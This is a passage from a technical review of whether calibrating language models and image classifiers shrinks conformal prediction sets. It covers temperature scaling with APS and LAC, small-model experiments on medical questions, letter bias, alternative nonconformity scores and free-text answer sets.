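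The growth in APS sets was spread across many images rather than driven by a few extreme ones. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the images got larger sets after scaling, about half kept the same size, and a small minority got smaller ones.

The larger sets did cover the classes more evenly. Dabah and Tirer measured how far coverage was from 90% in the 5% of classes where it was furthest off. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, scaling reduced this gap from 12.6 to 9.0 percentage points with APS and from 11.7 to 7.9 with RAPS. LAC showed no consistent change. Someone who cares about the classes with the worst coverage may therefore want to calibrate before using APS, even though the sets will be larger.

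The LAC results don't contradict Park and colleagues, who reported the largest sets instead of the average. A few huge sets can shrink without changing the average much. A 99% target also puts the cutoff among much smaller probabilities than a 90% target does, and scaling may reorder those smaller probabilities more.

Huang and Xi, who had helped make the general claim in 2023, tested it directly in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They applied six calibration methods to a ResNet50 classifier for CIFAR-100. All six reduced ECE, from 0.088 to between 0.030 and 0.044, but enlarged the prediction sets. At 90% coverage, APS sets grew from 4.91 classes to between 6.69 and 12.5, and RAPS sets grew from 2.56 to between 3.58 and 10.2.

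Temperature scaling caused the smallest increase for both scores. Label smoothing and mixup caused the largest increases. Both methods retrain the classifier, so they can change its ranking of the classes as well as the scale of its confidence.

Xi and colleagues found no clear pattern for LAC when they applied three corrections to each of three classifiers. The change in average set size ranged from a decrease of 0.05 classes to an increase of 0.19. Varying the temperature directly gave the smallest LAC sets at around T = 1, and making the model more confident than that enlarged them.

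APS behaved in the opposite way. For one ImageNet classifier, lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 reduced the average APS set from 20 classes to 5. More confident probabilities gave smaller sets, contrary to the common claim. The researchers therefore suggest choosing the temperature based on set size instead of calibration. Very low temperatures fail because the computer rounds the smallest probabilities to zero, and some sets then include every class.

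Later studies of newer image models mostly agree. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) compared temperatures of 1 and 1.1 in eight large pretrained vision models. The higher temperature lowered ECE in all eight. LAC sets changed by at most 0.02 classes, while APS sets grew in every model, for example from 9.50 to 11.11 classes in CLIP, a model trained on images and text. RAPS results were mixed, with slightly smaller sets in two models. Under APS, coverage of the worst-covered class improved in seven of the eight models.

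*LATA* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.6 to 1.4 in models that combine medical images with text. LAC sets again changed little and were smallest in the middle of the range, while APS and RAPS sets grew with temperature.

### Why softer probabilities enlarge APS sets

An option's APS score is the sum of its probability and those of all options ranked above it. Dabah and Tirer prove that, unless all the probabilities are equal, raising the temperature above 1 lowers this total for every option except the last, whose total is always 1. The threshold also falls, because it is one of these totals. Whether a set grows depends on whether its options' totals fall more than the threshold does.

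Suppose the threshold comes from a hard question with option probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, whose third option is correct. A new, easier question has probabilities of 0.88, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. With the simple version of APS, the running totals are:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard question | 0.40, 0.70, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.33, 0.61, 0.84, 1.00 |
| Easy question | 0.88, 0.94, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.62, 0.78, 0.91, 1.00 |

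The threshold falls only from 0.90 to 0.84 because the hard question's probabilities were already spread out. The easy question's first total falls further, from 0.88 to 0.62, so a second option now fits below the threshold and the question's set grows from one option to two.

For a high coverage target, the threshold usually comes from a hard question like this one, whereas most new questions are easier. Dabah and Tirer think this probably explains the growth, but they prove only part of it, and sets shrank for some images in their own data. Xi and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the average set size falls as the temperature falls. This is consistent with the explanation, but it doesn't prove that the average size itself falls.

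The effect of temperature also depends on the number of options. Suppose a model gives its top option 95% and divides the other 5% equally among the rest. A temperature of 1.2 raises the combined share of the rest to 9% if there are four options in total, but to 21% if there are 1,000. Most of the image results come from classifiers with 100 or 1,000 classes, so APS sets would probably change less on multiple-choice questions, where a set can hold only a few options.

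### Two small language models on medical questions

In November 2026, Mariya compared raw and temperature-scaled probabilities in two language models with about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Jais-adapted-7B-chat. Both ran at 4-bit precision and answered 2,816 four-option English questions and 4,927 Arabic questions, about a fifth of which had five options.

Mariya used LAC and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the questions, each time using a quarter of them to fit the temperature, another quarter to set the conformal threshold, and half to test the sets. Measured coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of the two models, two languages, three coverage targets and two kinds of probabilities.

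These are the results before and after scaling, at a target of 90%. The last two columns give the shares of questions whose set held a single option or every option:

| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE | Average set size | One option | All options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 0.388 → 0.068 | 2.51 → 2.51 | 30.3% → 23.4% | 33.1% → 24.6% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 0.487 → 0.035 | 3.25 → 3.26 | 13.0% → 4.9% | 51.7% → 39.6% |
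| Jais, English | 36.9% | 0.244 → 0.042 | 3.36 → 3.44 | 5.8% → 1.1% | 59.1% → 55.3% |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 0.308 → 0.042 | 3.63 → 3.68 | 1.9% → 0.2% | 58.9% → 66.6% |

Scaling removed between 82% and 93% of the calibration error, but the sets were about as large as before. The results at 80% and 95% coverage were similar. Across 12 comparisons of average set size, scaling made the sets slightly larger in eight, made them slightly smaller in three, and left them unchanged in one. The largest change was 0.08 options.

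Chance has a much larger effect than this. For Qwen in English, the average size of the scaled sets would fall between 2.24 and 2.71 options in 95% of cases, depending on which questions were in the split. A user with one batch of labelled questions could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of calibration.

The corrections were also large, with fitted temperatures of 8.7 and 10.9 for Qwen and 3.4 and 5.7 for Jais, compared with 1.0 to 1.8 for the image classifiers that Dabah and Tirer tested. Before scaling, Qwen gave its top answer a probability above 99% on 68.9% of the English questions, and only 65.6% of those answers were right. LAC can still work with such extreme probabilities because it uses only their order. If many correct answers have tiny probabilities, the cutoff is tiny too, and it still separates an option at 0.1% from one at 0.001%.

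Across the four rows, set size follows accuracy much more closely than calibration error, which is another reason to doubt that miscalibration caused the large sets. Before scaling, Jais in English had the lowest ECE, yet its sets were larger than Qwen's in either language. Qwen in Arabic had by far the highest ECE, but its sets were smaller than those of Jais in both languages.

Jais is also a real example of good calibration with almost useless sets. After scaling, its sets contained 86% of the options in English and 89% in Arabic, while sets of randomly chosen options would have needed to contain 90%. In one of the random splits, nearly all its scaled confidence values on the Arabic questions were close to either 27% or 33%, so they hardly distinguished one question from another.

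### The same average size, but different sets

Scaling did change which questions got small sets. In three of the four rows, it made both one-option sets and all-option sets less common, so more questions got a set of intermediate size.

The change in the order across questions probably explains this. At temperature 1, an option's place in the order depends mostly on how far it is behind the top option. When Qwen is very confident, the other options are all far behind and drop out together, but when it is less confident, they are all close enough to stay in. At temperature 9 or 11, the order depends more on how an option compares with the average for its question. Every question has at least one option above its average and one below it (unless all are equal), so a single cutoff is less likely to keep only the top option or all of them.

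The exception is Jais in Arabic, whose share of sets containing every option rose from 58.9% to 66.6%. The mix of four-option and five-option questions may partly explain this. A high temperature pulls probabilities toward 25% with four options and toward 20% with five. If the cutoff is near 20%, many four-option questions keep all their options, while five-option questions lose some.

Correcting Qwen's overconfidence reduced the share of questions that a system would answer if it responded only when the set held a single option. The share fell from 30.3% to 23.4% in English and from 13.0% to 4.9% in Arabic. The common argument predicts that better calibration would instead make such a system abstain less often.

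One-option sets were more reliable after scaling. The share containing the correct answer rose from 83.8% to 86.7% in English and from 70.8% to 78.1% in Arabic. Per 1,000 English questions, that is roughly 254 right answers and 49 wrong ones before scaling, and 203 right and 31 wrong after. One-option sets still fell short of the 90% target because the guarantee covers all sets together, and sets containing every option are always right.

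Coverage also remained uneven across subjects. With scaled probabilities, Qwen's sets contained the correct answer for 81% of the 74 English microbiology questions and 78% of the 128 Arabic surgery questions. These samples are small, so the exact figures are uncertain, and Mariya describes them as exploratory.

### How far two models can settle the question

Mariya's experiment disproves the claim that removing a small model's overconfidence must shrink its prediction sets. It includes a case with an ECE of nearly 0.5, which left plenty of room for the sets to shrink, but they did not shrink meaningfully. The result also agrees with the image studies of LAC and with the proof for two options.

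The experiment tested only two models, so it can't establish how often this happens. Both had about 7 billion parameters and ran at the same precision, and each was tested with one prompt format. Their accuracy was between 31% and 56%, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in a small model that gets 80% or 90% of its answers right. The image classifiers were that accurate and showed equally small changes with LAC, but they are a different kind of model.

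The experiment also covers only one score and one kind of correction. Mariya didn't test APS or RAPS, which respond to temperature much more strongly in image models. The study also didn't try to remove Jais's preference for option C, a form of miscalibration that temperature scaling doesn't remove. Correcting it could change which option comes first and might make the sets smaller. However, counting only Latin letters halved Jais's share of C answers in Arabic but barely changed its accuracy and AUROC, so the bias doesn't fully explain Jais's weak results.

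The other language-model evidence is less direct. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) used APS to build sets of possible next tokens and tried five temperatures between 0.05 and 1. A temperature of 0.1 gave the smallest average sets, with 89.7% coverage. Sharpening the probabilities made the sets smaller, as it did for APS in image classifiers. However, a token vocabulary resembles an image classifier's long list of classes more than it resembles the options in a multiple-choice question.

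Calibration methods that do more than rescale may be more likely to shrink the sets. *JUCAL* (2026) jointly corrects two kinds of uncertainty, one from the data and one from the model. In tests on text and image classification, its conformal sets were as small as those of the competing methods or smaller. Because it treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently, it can change how questions compare with each other in ways that a single temperature can't, so its results are compatible with Mariya's.

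## What else decides how large the sets are, and can they be made smaller?

Accuracy has the largest effect on set size, because a one-option set can contain the correct answer only if the model ranks that answer first. Much of the remaining variation in size depends on how well the model ranks its other options and how well its confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. A different nonconformity score can make the sets smaller, but most reductions so far have been modest, and no score can add information missing from the model.

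### The smallest sets that accuracy allows

Suppose a model answers a fraction a of the questions correctly, the coverage target c is higher than a, and every set contains the model's top option.

1. The top option is correct on a share a of the questions, so one-option sets can't cover more than that.
2. To reach the target, the sets must also contain the correct answer on at least c − a of the questions where the top option is wrong. Each of those sets needs two or more options.
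3. The average set size is therefore at least 1 + (c − a).

In Mariya's tests, Qwen2.5-7B answered 56.1% of the English medical questions correctly, so its sets had to average at least 1.34 options to reach 90% coverage. They averaged 2.51. An average of 1.34 would have required adding a second option only when the model's first answer was wrong, and that second option would always have had to be right.

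An example shows what fills the gap. Half of the questions are easy for a model and half are hard, and its choices are correct this often:

| Questions | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Hard | 32% | 28% | 24% | 16% |
| All | 64% | 15% | 12.5% | 8.5% |

The correct answer is among the model's first two choices on 79% of all questions (the top-two accuracy) and among its first three on 91.5%. If the model doesn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones and gives every question the probabilities in the bottom row, every set needs three options to reach 90% coverage. If it gives each question the probabilities from its own row, a LAC cutoff of 24% keeps one option on easy questions and three on hard ones, which gives exactly 90% coverage with an average of two options. Accuracy is 64% and the probabilities are perfectly calibrated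 for all four options in both cases, so the average set is a third smaller in the second case only because of discrimination.

### The target, the number of options and letter bias

The second version of this model produces sets that average 1.5 options at a 75% target, 2 at 90% and 2.5 at 95%. The sets grow faster as the target rises because the remaining correct answers are the ones the model ranks lowest.

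At 90% coverage, uninformative scores give sets that average 3.6 options on a four-option test and 9 on a ten-option test. An average of three options is therefore only slightly smaller than uninformative scores would give on the four-option test, but a third of the size they would give on the ten-option test.

Letter bias enlarges sets by changing how the model ranks the options. Suppose B is the correct answer to two four-option questions. On the first, an unbiased model gives B 70% and each other option 10%. On the second, it gives A 30%, B 40%, C 20% and D 10%. A cutoff of 40% keeps only B on both questions.

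Suppose the model favours the letter A, which quadruples A's weight before the probabilities are rescaled. On the first question, A rises to 31% and B falls to 54%. On the second, A rises to 63% and B falls to 21%. The cutoff has to drop to 21% to keep B in the second question's set. Both sets then include A as well, so they grow from one option to two.

Khan and colleagues averaged over several orders of the options, which removes this kind of bias and so should also make the sets smaller.

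### Harder subjects get larger sets

In an early study of language models, *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that set size varied with accuracy even where calibration was good. They tested the 13-billion-parameter version of the original LLaMA on 16 MMLU subjects. They averaged its option probabilities over ten prompts, each with a different worked example, and built LAC sets with a 90% target.

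ECE was between 1% and 7% in every subject, so the model was only slightly miscalibrated. Its prediction sets were still large in subjects where it did badly, such as formal logic and college chemistry. Marketing, one of the easier subjects, had the highest ECE but smaller sets.

Kumar and colleagues also tried sets with the same number of top options for every question. Coverage fell sharply as these sets got smaller, whereas even the conformal sets with only one option came close to 90% coverage in most subjects. The model's confidence must therefore have separated easy questions from hard ones fairly well. The thresholds came from as few as 50 labelled questions per subject, though the team averaged the results over 100 random splits.

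### Do larger and instruction-tuned models have larger sets?

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that more accurate models can have larger sets, that larger models can have larger sets than smaller ones, and that instruction tuning tends to enlarge sets. These results seem to conflict with the discussion above.

The study tested nine open model series on five tasks, each with 10,000 questions: general knowledge, reading comprehension, commonsense inference, choosing a reply in a dialogue, and choosing a summary of a document. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct. The target coverage was 90%, and the main reported set sizes are averages of the LAC and APS results.

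The choice to average matters because APS gave some of the strongest models very large sets. On commonsense inference, Qwen 14B was 91.0% accurate, and its LAC sets averaged 1.01 options per question. Its APS sets averaged 3.03 options and covered 99.2% of the questions, far above the target. The researchers used APS without randomization. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, the running totals for the lower-ranked options are all close to 1, and rounding can make them tie. Such ties would explain the excess coverage.

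Ye and colleagues name four cases in which a much more accurate model had larger sets. The table gives the set size of the more accurate model first:

| Task | Models and accuracy | LAC and APS averaged | LAC alone | Averaged, without the two extra options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | InternLM 7B (43.7%), MPT 7B (24.4%) | 3.63, 3.59 | 3.54, 3.62 | 3.13, 3.75 |
| Knowledge | Qwen 7B (55.2%), Llama 2 7B (45.6%) | 3.26, 3.20 | 2.82, 3.05 | 2.78, 3.45 |
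| Commonsense | Qwen 14B (91.0%), Yi 6B (76.5%) | 2.02, 1.88 | 1.01, 1.53 | 1.54, 1.77 |
| Summaries | InternLM 7B (34.4%), Falcon 7B (24.7%) | 4.47, 3.92 | 4.43, 3.93 | 3.69, 3.77 |

Three of the four reversals disappear under LAC alone. The fourth depends on the two extra options, "I don't know" and "None of the above". InternLM's sets for summaries averaged more than four options although only four could be correct, so many must have included at least one of the extra two. Without those two options, the more accurate model has the smaller sets in all four cases, even when the average includes APS.

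The results from LAC alone also give little support to the claim that larger models can have larger sets. Under LAC, Qwen 14B had smaller sets than Qwen 7B on all five tasks, as did Llama 2 13B compared with Llama 2 7B. For Qwen 72B, Ye and colleagues report LAC alone only on summaries, where its sets averaged about 1.66 options across three prompt formats, compared with 2.26 for Qwen 14B. When LAC and APS are averaged, the 72B model has larger sets on dialogue and reading comprehension, but removing the extra options reverses the dialogue result. On reading comprehension, LAC already gave Qwen 14B exactly one option per question, and the 72B model was even more accurate, so the remaining difference almost certainly comes from APS.

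The result for instruction tuning is harder to check because Ye and colleagues report it only as an average of LAC and APS. With the same prompt format, the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B were more accurate than the base versions but had larger sets. If tuning made the probabilities sharper, APS without randomization could enlarge the sets by itself. Chat models may also give more probability to "I don't know", which can only enlarge sets in this design. The finding may still be right, but it needs to be tested with LAC alone.

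The original claim is partly right, because accuracy doesn't fully determine set size, even under LAC. On summaries, Llama 2 7B was 45.6% accurate and its sets averaged 3.45 options, while Qwen 7B was only 32.5% accurate but its sets averaged 2.93. The task's design probably explains the difference. Each question had a correct summary, a false summary of the same document, and two summaries taken from other questions. A model that rejects the unrelated summaries but can't distinguish between the other two will be right about half the time, with only two options in its sets. Qwen 14B came close to this, with 49.3% accuracy and an average of 2.26 options. The correct summary must have been among its top two choices much more often than its accuracy suggests.

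Across all five tasks, the six models with an accuracy of about 60% or more had average LAC sets of 1.64 to 2.31 options, while the five models below 50% had average sets of 3.03 to 3.75. The two weakest, MPT 7B and Falcon 7B, were 27% and 25% accurate. Their sets averaged 3.57 and 3.75 options, close to the 3.6 that a model guessing among the four possible letters would need.

### Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters

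Ke, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested two Llama 3.2 and two Qwen2.5 models on 2,000 four-option questions from each of three tests. They drew 20 one-letter answers per question and used one minus an option's frequency as its nonconformity score. These are the average set sizes on MMLU at different coverage targets:

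| Model | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.89 | 3.32 | 2.83 | 2.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.43 | 1.66 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.06 | 0.83 |

The sets from Qwen2.5 3B shrink from all four options at an 80% target to about one at 70%. A lack of knowledge would normally produce a more gradual change. The likely cause is that 20 draws are too few to measure small probabilities. An option with a probability of 1% has an 82% chance of never appearing in 20 draws, and it then gets the same score as an option with a probability of one in a million. If the correct answer is missing from all 20 draws on more than a share α of the labelled questions, the threshold becomes 1 and every option enters every set.

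Overconfidence therefore enlarges sets under this score, unlike under LAC with option probabilities. A model that gives its top option 99.9% will almost always choose it in all 20 samples. Reading the option probabilities directly avoids the problem. When that isn't possible, sampling at a higher temperature should help, because unlikely options then appear more often.

Other results from Ke and colleagues fit this explanation. Option probabilities had a higher AUROC than frequencies in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the largest difference was for Qwen2.5 3B on MMLU, with 0.778 against 0.621. Their Llama results need more caution because two of the tables conflict if they describe the same sets. For the 3-billion-parameter model on MedMCQA with a 90% target, the sets in one table contain all four options, so they must include the correct answer, but in another table 13% to 20% of the sets missed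 it.

### Better prompts and separate thresholds

Anything that raises accuracy can shrink the sets without a new score. Ye and colleagues put one to five worked examples in each prompt. For Llama 2 70B, this raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 72.2% and reduced the average set from 2.72 options to 2.16. For Yi 34B, accuracy rose by only about one point and the sets grew slightly, from 1.88 to 1.93. Both models are much larger than those that run on a laptop, but the method is easy to try on a small model. The main drawback is that the model has to process a longer prompt for every question.

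Computing a separate threshold for each task also made the sets smaller. Qwen 14B's sets averaged 2.39 options with one threshold for all five tasks and 2.17 with separate thresholds. The weakest models' sets barely shrank. Qwen 1.8B's average went from 3.39 to 3.38, because its sets were large on nearly every task.

### Fitting the temperature to set size

Because ordinary temperature scaling usually enlarges APS sets, Xi and colleagues proposed conformal temperature scaling, which fits the temperature for smaller sets instead. The ideal APS threshold for a question equals the score of its correct answer, because the set then stops exactly at that answer. A higher threshold can let in unnecessary options, and a lower one misses the answer. The method works like this:

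1. Compute the APS threshold at a given temperature on one part of the labelled data.
2. On a second part, subtract each correct answer's score from that threshold, square the difference and average the results.
3. Choose the temperature with the lowest average.
4. Compute the final threshold on a third part, which keeps the coverage guarantee.

They tested it on two text classifiers, built by adding a trained output layer to BERT and to the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. AG News has four news topics and DBpedia has 14 categories. At 90% coverage, the average APS sets were:

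| Test | Model | Before | Fitted temperature | Fitted Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT | 2.11 | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| AG News | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 2.02 | 1.91 | 1.75 |
| DBpedia | BERT | 3.56 | 2.91 | 2.96 |
| DBpedia | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 3.17 | 2.18 | 1.83 |

The gains were smaller with four classes than with 14, so a four-option question may not offer much room for improvement. The last column is puzzling because this form of Platt scaling, as the paper describes it, should give the same best result as a single temperature. It multiplies all the raw scores by one number and adds a second number to all of them, but softmax cancels the addition. Either the offsets differed between classes, or the search for a temperature did not find the best one.

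The method adds little computation, but it needs labelled data to fit the temperature as well as to set the threshold. Xi and colleagues used half of their calibration data for each. The new temperature can also make the displayed confidence less accurate. On ImageNet, the fitted temperatures at 90% coverage were between 0.52 and 0.79, which makes the models more confident. A system that shows users a confidence figure would need to correct that figure separately.

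Xi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not improve conditional coverage, and it could make it worse. In Dabah and Tirer's image tests, higher temperatures gave more even coverage across classes, so lower ones probably do the opposite. More even coverage is the main reason to choose APS over LAC, so LAC may be simpler for someone who only wants a small average set. On ImageNet, the fitted temperature reduced DenseNet121's APS sets from 9.27 classes to 4.75, while Dabah and Tirer got 2.73 with ordinary LAC and the same type of classifier.

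A weak classifier can gain a lot from the method and still have large sets. The APS sets of ResNet18, the smallest ResNet in the ImageNet tests, fell from 14.09 classes to 7.53, which is still more than the 6.95 classes that the larger ResNet101 had before any fitting.

### Scores from hidden layers

A model's intermediate layers may contain information about an answer that its final probabilities don't show. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, use this idea in a method called CONFIDE. They represent each text by its activations at a chosen layer and look for similar texts in the training data. The nonconformity score of a candidate class is:

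score = average distance to the nearest examples of that class / average distance to the nearest examples of other classes

If a text is 0.1 away from examples of one class and 0.4 away from the others, the first class scores 0.25 and is a good fit. In one failure the paper describes, both distances were between 0.16 and 0.17, so the score was close to 1 and the set contained both classes.

The models were BERT-tiny and BERT-small, with about 4 and 29 million parameters, and two larger RoBERTa models. All are classifiers trained for a single task, and even the largest is smaller than the chat models in the other studies. The main measure seems to be the share of questions whose set holds only the correct class, though the paper's formula can't give more than 0.5 on a two-class task and many of the reported values are above 0.8. Compared with a score based on softmax probabilities, this measure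 rose for BERT-tiny from 0.807 to 0.853 on a test of duplicate questions and from 0.828 to 0.835 on film reviews. Vellore and Jha tried different layers and other settings and report the best configuration for each measure, so some of these small gains may come from that selection.

Coverage within individual classes was a serious problem. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, BERT-tiny answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose answer was "false", and the sets often missed the correct answer to these. Overall coverage still looked close to the target because coverage of the "true" questions compensated for the misses. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 69.0%, but a model could get that score by calling every sentence grammatical, since about 69% of the test sentences are. Coverage of the ungrammatical sentences fell to zero once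 α exceeded 0.25. Using a separate threshold for each class helped on both tests but didn't fully solve the problem.

CONFIDE also has to store the training examples' activations and search them for every new text. Some configurations of the largest model ran out of GPU memory on long texts. A better score did little to shrink a weak classifier's sets. On RTE, which has two classes, BERT-tiny's sets averaged 1.99 classes when its predictions were correct, and RoBERTa-base's averaged 1.84.

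Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, applied a different hidden-layer score to five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They turned the activations at every layer into next-token probabilities, once with the question in the prompt and once without it. An answer's score is how much more probable the question makes it, added up over the layers. They rescaled this score within each question and averaged it, with equal weight, with the answer's frequency among repeated samples.

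The improvement was largest when the labelled questions came from a different subject than the test questions. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the average set shrank from 2.17 options with an earlier sampling method to 1.80, and the share of sets that missed the correct answer fell from 14.4% to 11.9%. When the labelled and test questions both came from MedMCQA, the average set shrank only from 1.70 to 1.63 options for Qwen2.5 7B and from 1.64 to 1.58 for Llama 3.1 8B.

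On MMLU-Pro, the new score shrank the sets by about 17% for both the 3-billion and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The smaller model's sets averaged 1.91 options with the new score, compared with 2.03 for the larger model with the old score. Wang and colleagues also compared miss rates among sets of different sizes, as a rough check on conditional coverage. On MMLU-Pro, the results improved for four of the five models and got slightly worse for Vicuna 13B.

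The method needs access to every layer, plus 20 samples for each four-option question or 50 for each MMLU-Pro question. The sampling seems avoidable for multiple choice, because each answer is a single token and all the samples come from one probability distribution, which anyone with access to the layers can read directly. The rescaling also discards some information. Whenever the samples contain different answers, the best one gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so the leading answer gets the same value in this half of the score whether the question is hard or easy.

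### Scores that penalize unstable options

The third approach uses the fact that rephrasing a question changes a model's scores. Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, score every option several times and penalize those whose scores vary a lot. They use empirical Bayes, which means estimating the typical range of scores from the data and using it to correct each score.

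In the simplest version, scores have an overall mean μ and variance τ², and an option's observed score s has a noise variance σ². The corrected score is:

corrected score = (τ² × s + σ² × μ) / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose μ is 0 and τ² is 1. An option with a score of 2 and a noise variance of 0.25 gets a corrected score of 1.6. Another option, with a score of 2.5 and a noise variance of 4, gets a corrected score of 0.5. The correction reverses the order that a single run would give.

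The final nonconformity score, called an r-value, also uses the uncertainty that remains after this correction. The r-value measures how high an option could plausibly rank, and smaller is better. A second version makes no assumption about the shape of the noise and counts how often each option comes first, in the top two, and so on across the runs.

The usual coverage guarantee still holds, but only on average over all questions. Zeng and colleagues also prove that the sets get smaller under certain conditions. One of their two results assumes that wrong options with moderately noisy scores are no more likely to enter the new sets than the old ones, which is already most of the conclusion. The other result, which compares the method with simple averaging over runs, holds only if every option's score is noisy enough.

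Testing ten rephrasings on a small language model takes about ten passes per question. If the scores barely change across the rephrasings, the method gives nearly the same sets as ordinary conformal prediction. For models with a strong letter bias, reordering the options might be a better source of variation than rephrasing, since an option that ranks high only in position A would then look unstable. Like agreement among repeated samples, the r-value can't reveal mistakes that the model makes consistently.

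## What changes when the answer is free text?

Conformal prediction still works when a model writes its own answers, but the sets can contain only answers that the model has generated, and a small model may never generate the right one. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 2,104 questions 50 times each. For 39% of the questions, none of the 50 answers matched the correct one, so no threshold or recalibration could put the correct answer into the set.

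### Why there is no list to filter

Conformal prediction can score every option in a multiple-choice question, but free text has too many possible answers to score them all. Gemma 2B, the model used in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, which allows about 10^54 ten-token answers.

Many of those answers also mean the same thing. "Venus", "It's Venus" and "the second planet from the Sun" all correctly identify the planet with the hottest surface. Suppose a model gives "Venus" a probability of 25%, "It's Venus" 20% and "Mercury" 30%. The most probable text, "Mercury", is wrong, although the model assigns the correct meaning a probability of at least 45%.

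When the answer is free text, a system has to sample some answers and work with those. If each attempt at a question independently has a 30% chance of being right, seven attempts give a better than 90% chance of at least one right answer. If the chance is 2%, passing 90% takes 114 attempts.

### Sets of next tokens

A complete list does exist for a single step, because the next token has to come from the vocabulary. The Gemma 2B study built APS sets for the first token of each answer on SQuAD, a reading test, with 3,000 questions for calibration, 2,000 for testing and a target of 90%:

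| Method | Set coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain APS | 91.2% | 847 |
| Restricted vocabulary | 90.8% | 142 |
| Temperature of 0.1 | 76.4% | 3.1 |
| Both changes | 89.7% | 4.3 |

Plain APS kept adding tokens until their total probability passed 98.5%, and the last few percentage points were spread over hundreds of unlikely tokens. The vocabulary-aware method first removes control tokens, placeholders and every token whose probability never exceeded 1 in 100,000 on separate validation examples, which leaves 55,721 tokens. If these include the right token for a share p of questions, coverage is at least (1 − α) × p. On the validation examples, p was 100%.

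The 76.4% coverage in the third row is suspicious. Split conformal prediction should cover about 90% at any fixed temperature if the user recomputes the threshold, so the study may have reused an old threshold or made some other error. The average of 4.3 tokens also depends on the temperature, so it needs replication.

Even a correct set of four tokens gives a user little information. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the set was "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". For the atomic number of oxygen, it was "8", "eight" and "the". Here "8" and "eight" are the same answer, and "the" could begin a right answer or a wrong one. The guarantee also covers only one token. If each of ten successive sets independently had a 90% chance of containing the right token, all ten would do so only 35% of the time. Such sets are probably more useful to software that chooses tokens than to a person who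 wants an answer.

### Conformal language modeling

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build sets of whole answers instead. They calibrate the sampling process, so they don't need a list. For each question, the method does the following:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if its quality is below a cutoff. Their quality score is the answer's probability under the model, adjusted for length.
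3. Reject it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise, add it.
4. Stop if the confidence in the whole set has reached a third cutoff, or after a maximum number of samples, which was 20 in their experiments. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The method uses labelled questions to choose the three cutoffs. The user picks a tolerated miss rate ε, and the method tests many combinations of cutoffs. For each combination, it counts the misses, which are labelled questions whose set has no acceptable answer, and calculates how likely so few misses would be if the true miss rate were ε. Suppose ε is 30% and there are 200 labelled questions. If a combination has 45 misses, the probability is about 1%, which is good evidence that its true miss rate is below 30%. With 55 misses, the probability is about 25%, so the combination fails even though its observed miss rate is 27.5%.

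The method corrects for testing many combinations, then picks the passing one with the best balance of small sets and few wasted samples. If none passes, it returns no sets at all. The guarantee is:

P(long-run share of questions whose set has an acceptable answer ≥ 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability is over the draw of labelled questions, and Quach and colleagues set δ to 5%. This guarantee is stricter than the ordinary conformal guarantee, which holds only on average over such draws. It also requires the slightly stronger assumption that the questions are drawn independently from one distribution.

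The guarantee is that most sets contain at least one acceptable answer, but it doesn't identify that answer or indicate how many of the others are wrong. For long answers such as radiology reports, Quach and colleagues add a separate calibration that selects individual sentences, with its own limit on how often any selected sentence is wrong.

On TriviaQA, with the 13-billion-parameter version of the original LLaMA, the method's average miss rate never exceeded the target. Measuring confidence in the set by the answers' probabilities, instead of just counting samples, reduced the average set size by more than half over the range of targets the method could reach.

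### Grouping answers by meaning

Other methods score an answer by how often it appears among the samples, which requires deciding which answers are the same. Suppose ten samples for the planet question are "Venus" three times, "It's Venus" twice, "Mercury" four times and "Mars" once. Mercury leads if each distinct text is counted separately, but grouping the answers by meaning gives Venus 50%, Mercury 40% and Mars 10%.

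Azizi groups answers by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The first answer starts a group, and every answer with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it joins. The first answer left over starts the next group, and so on. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

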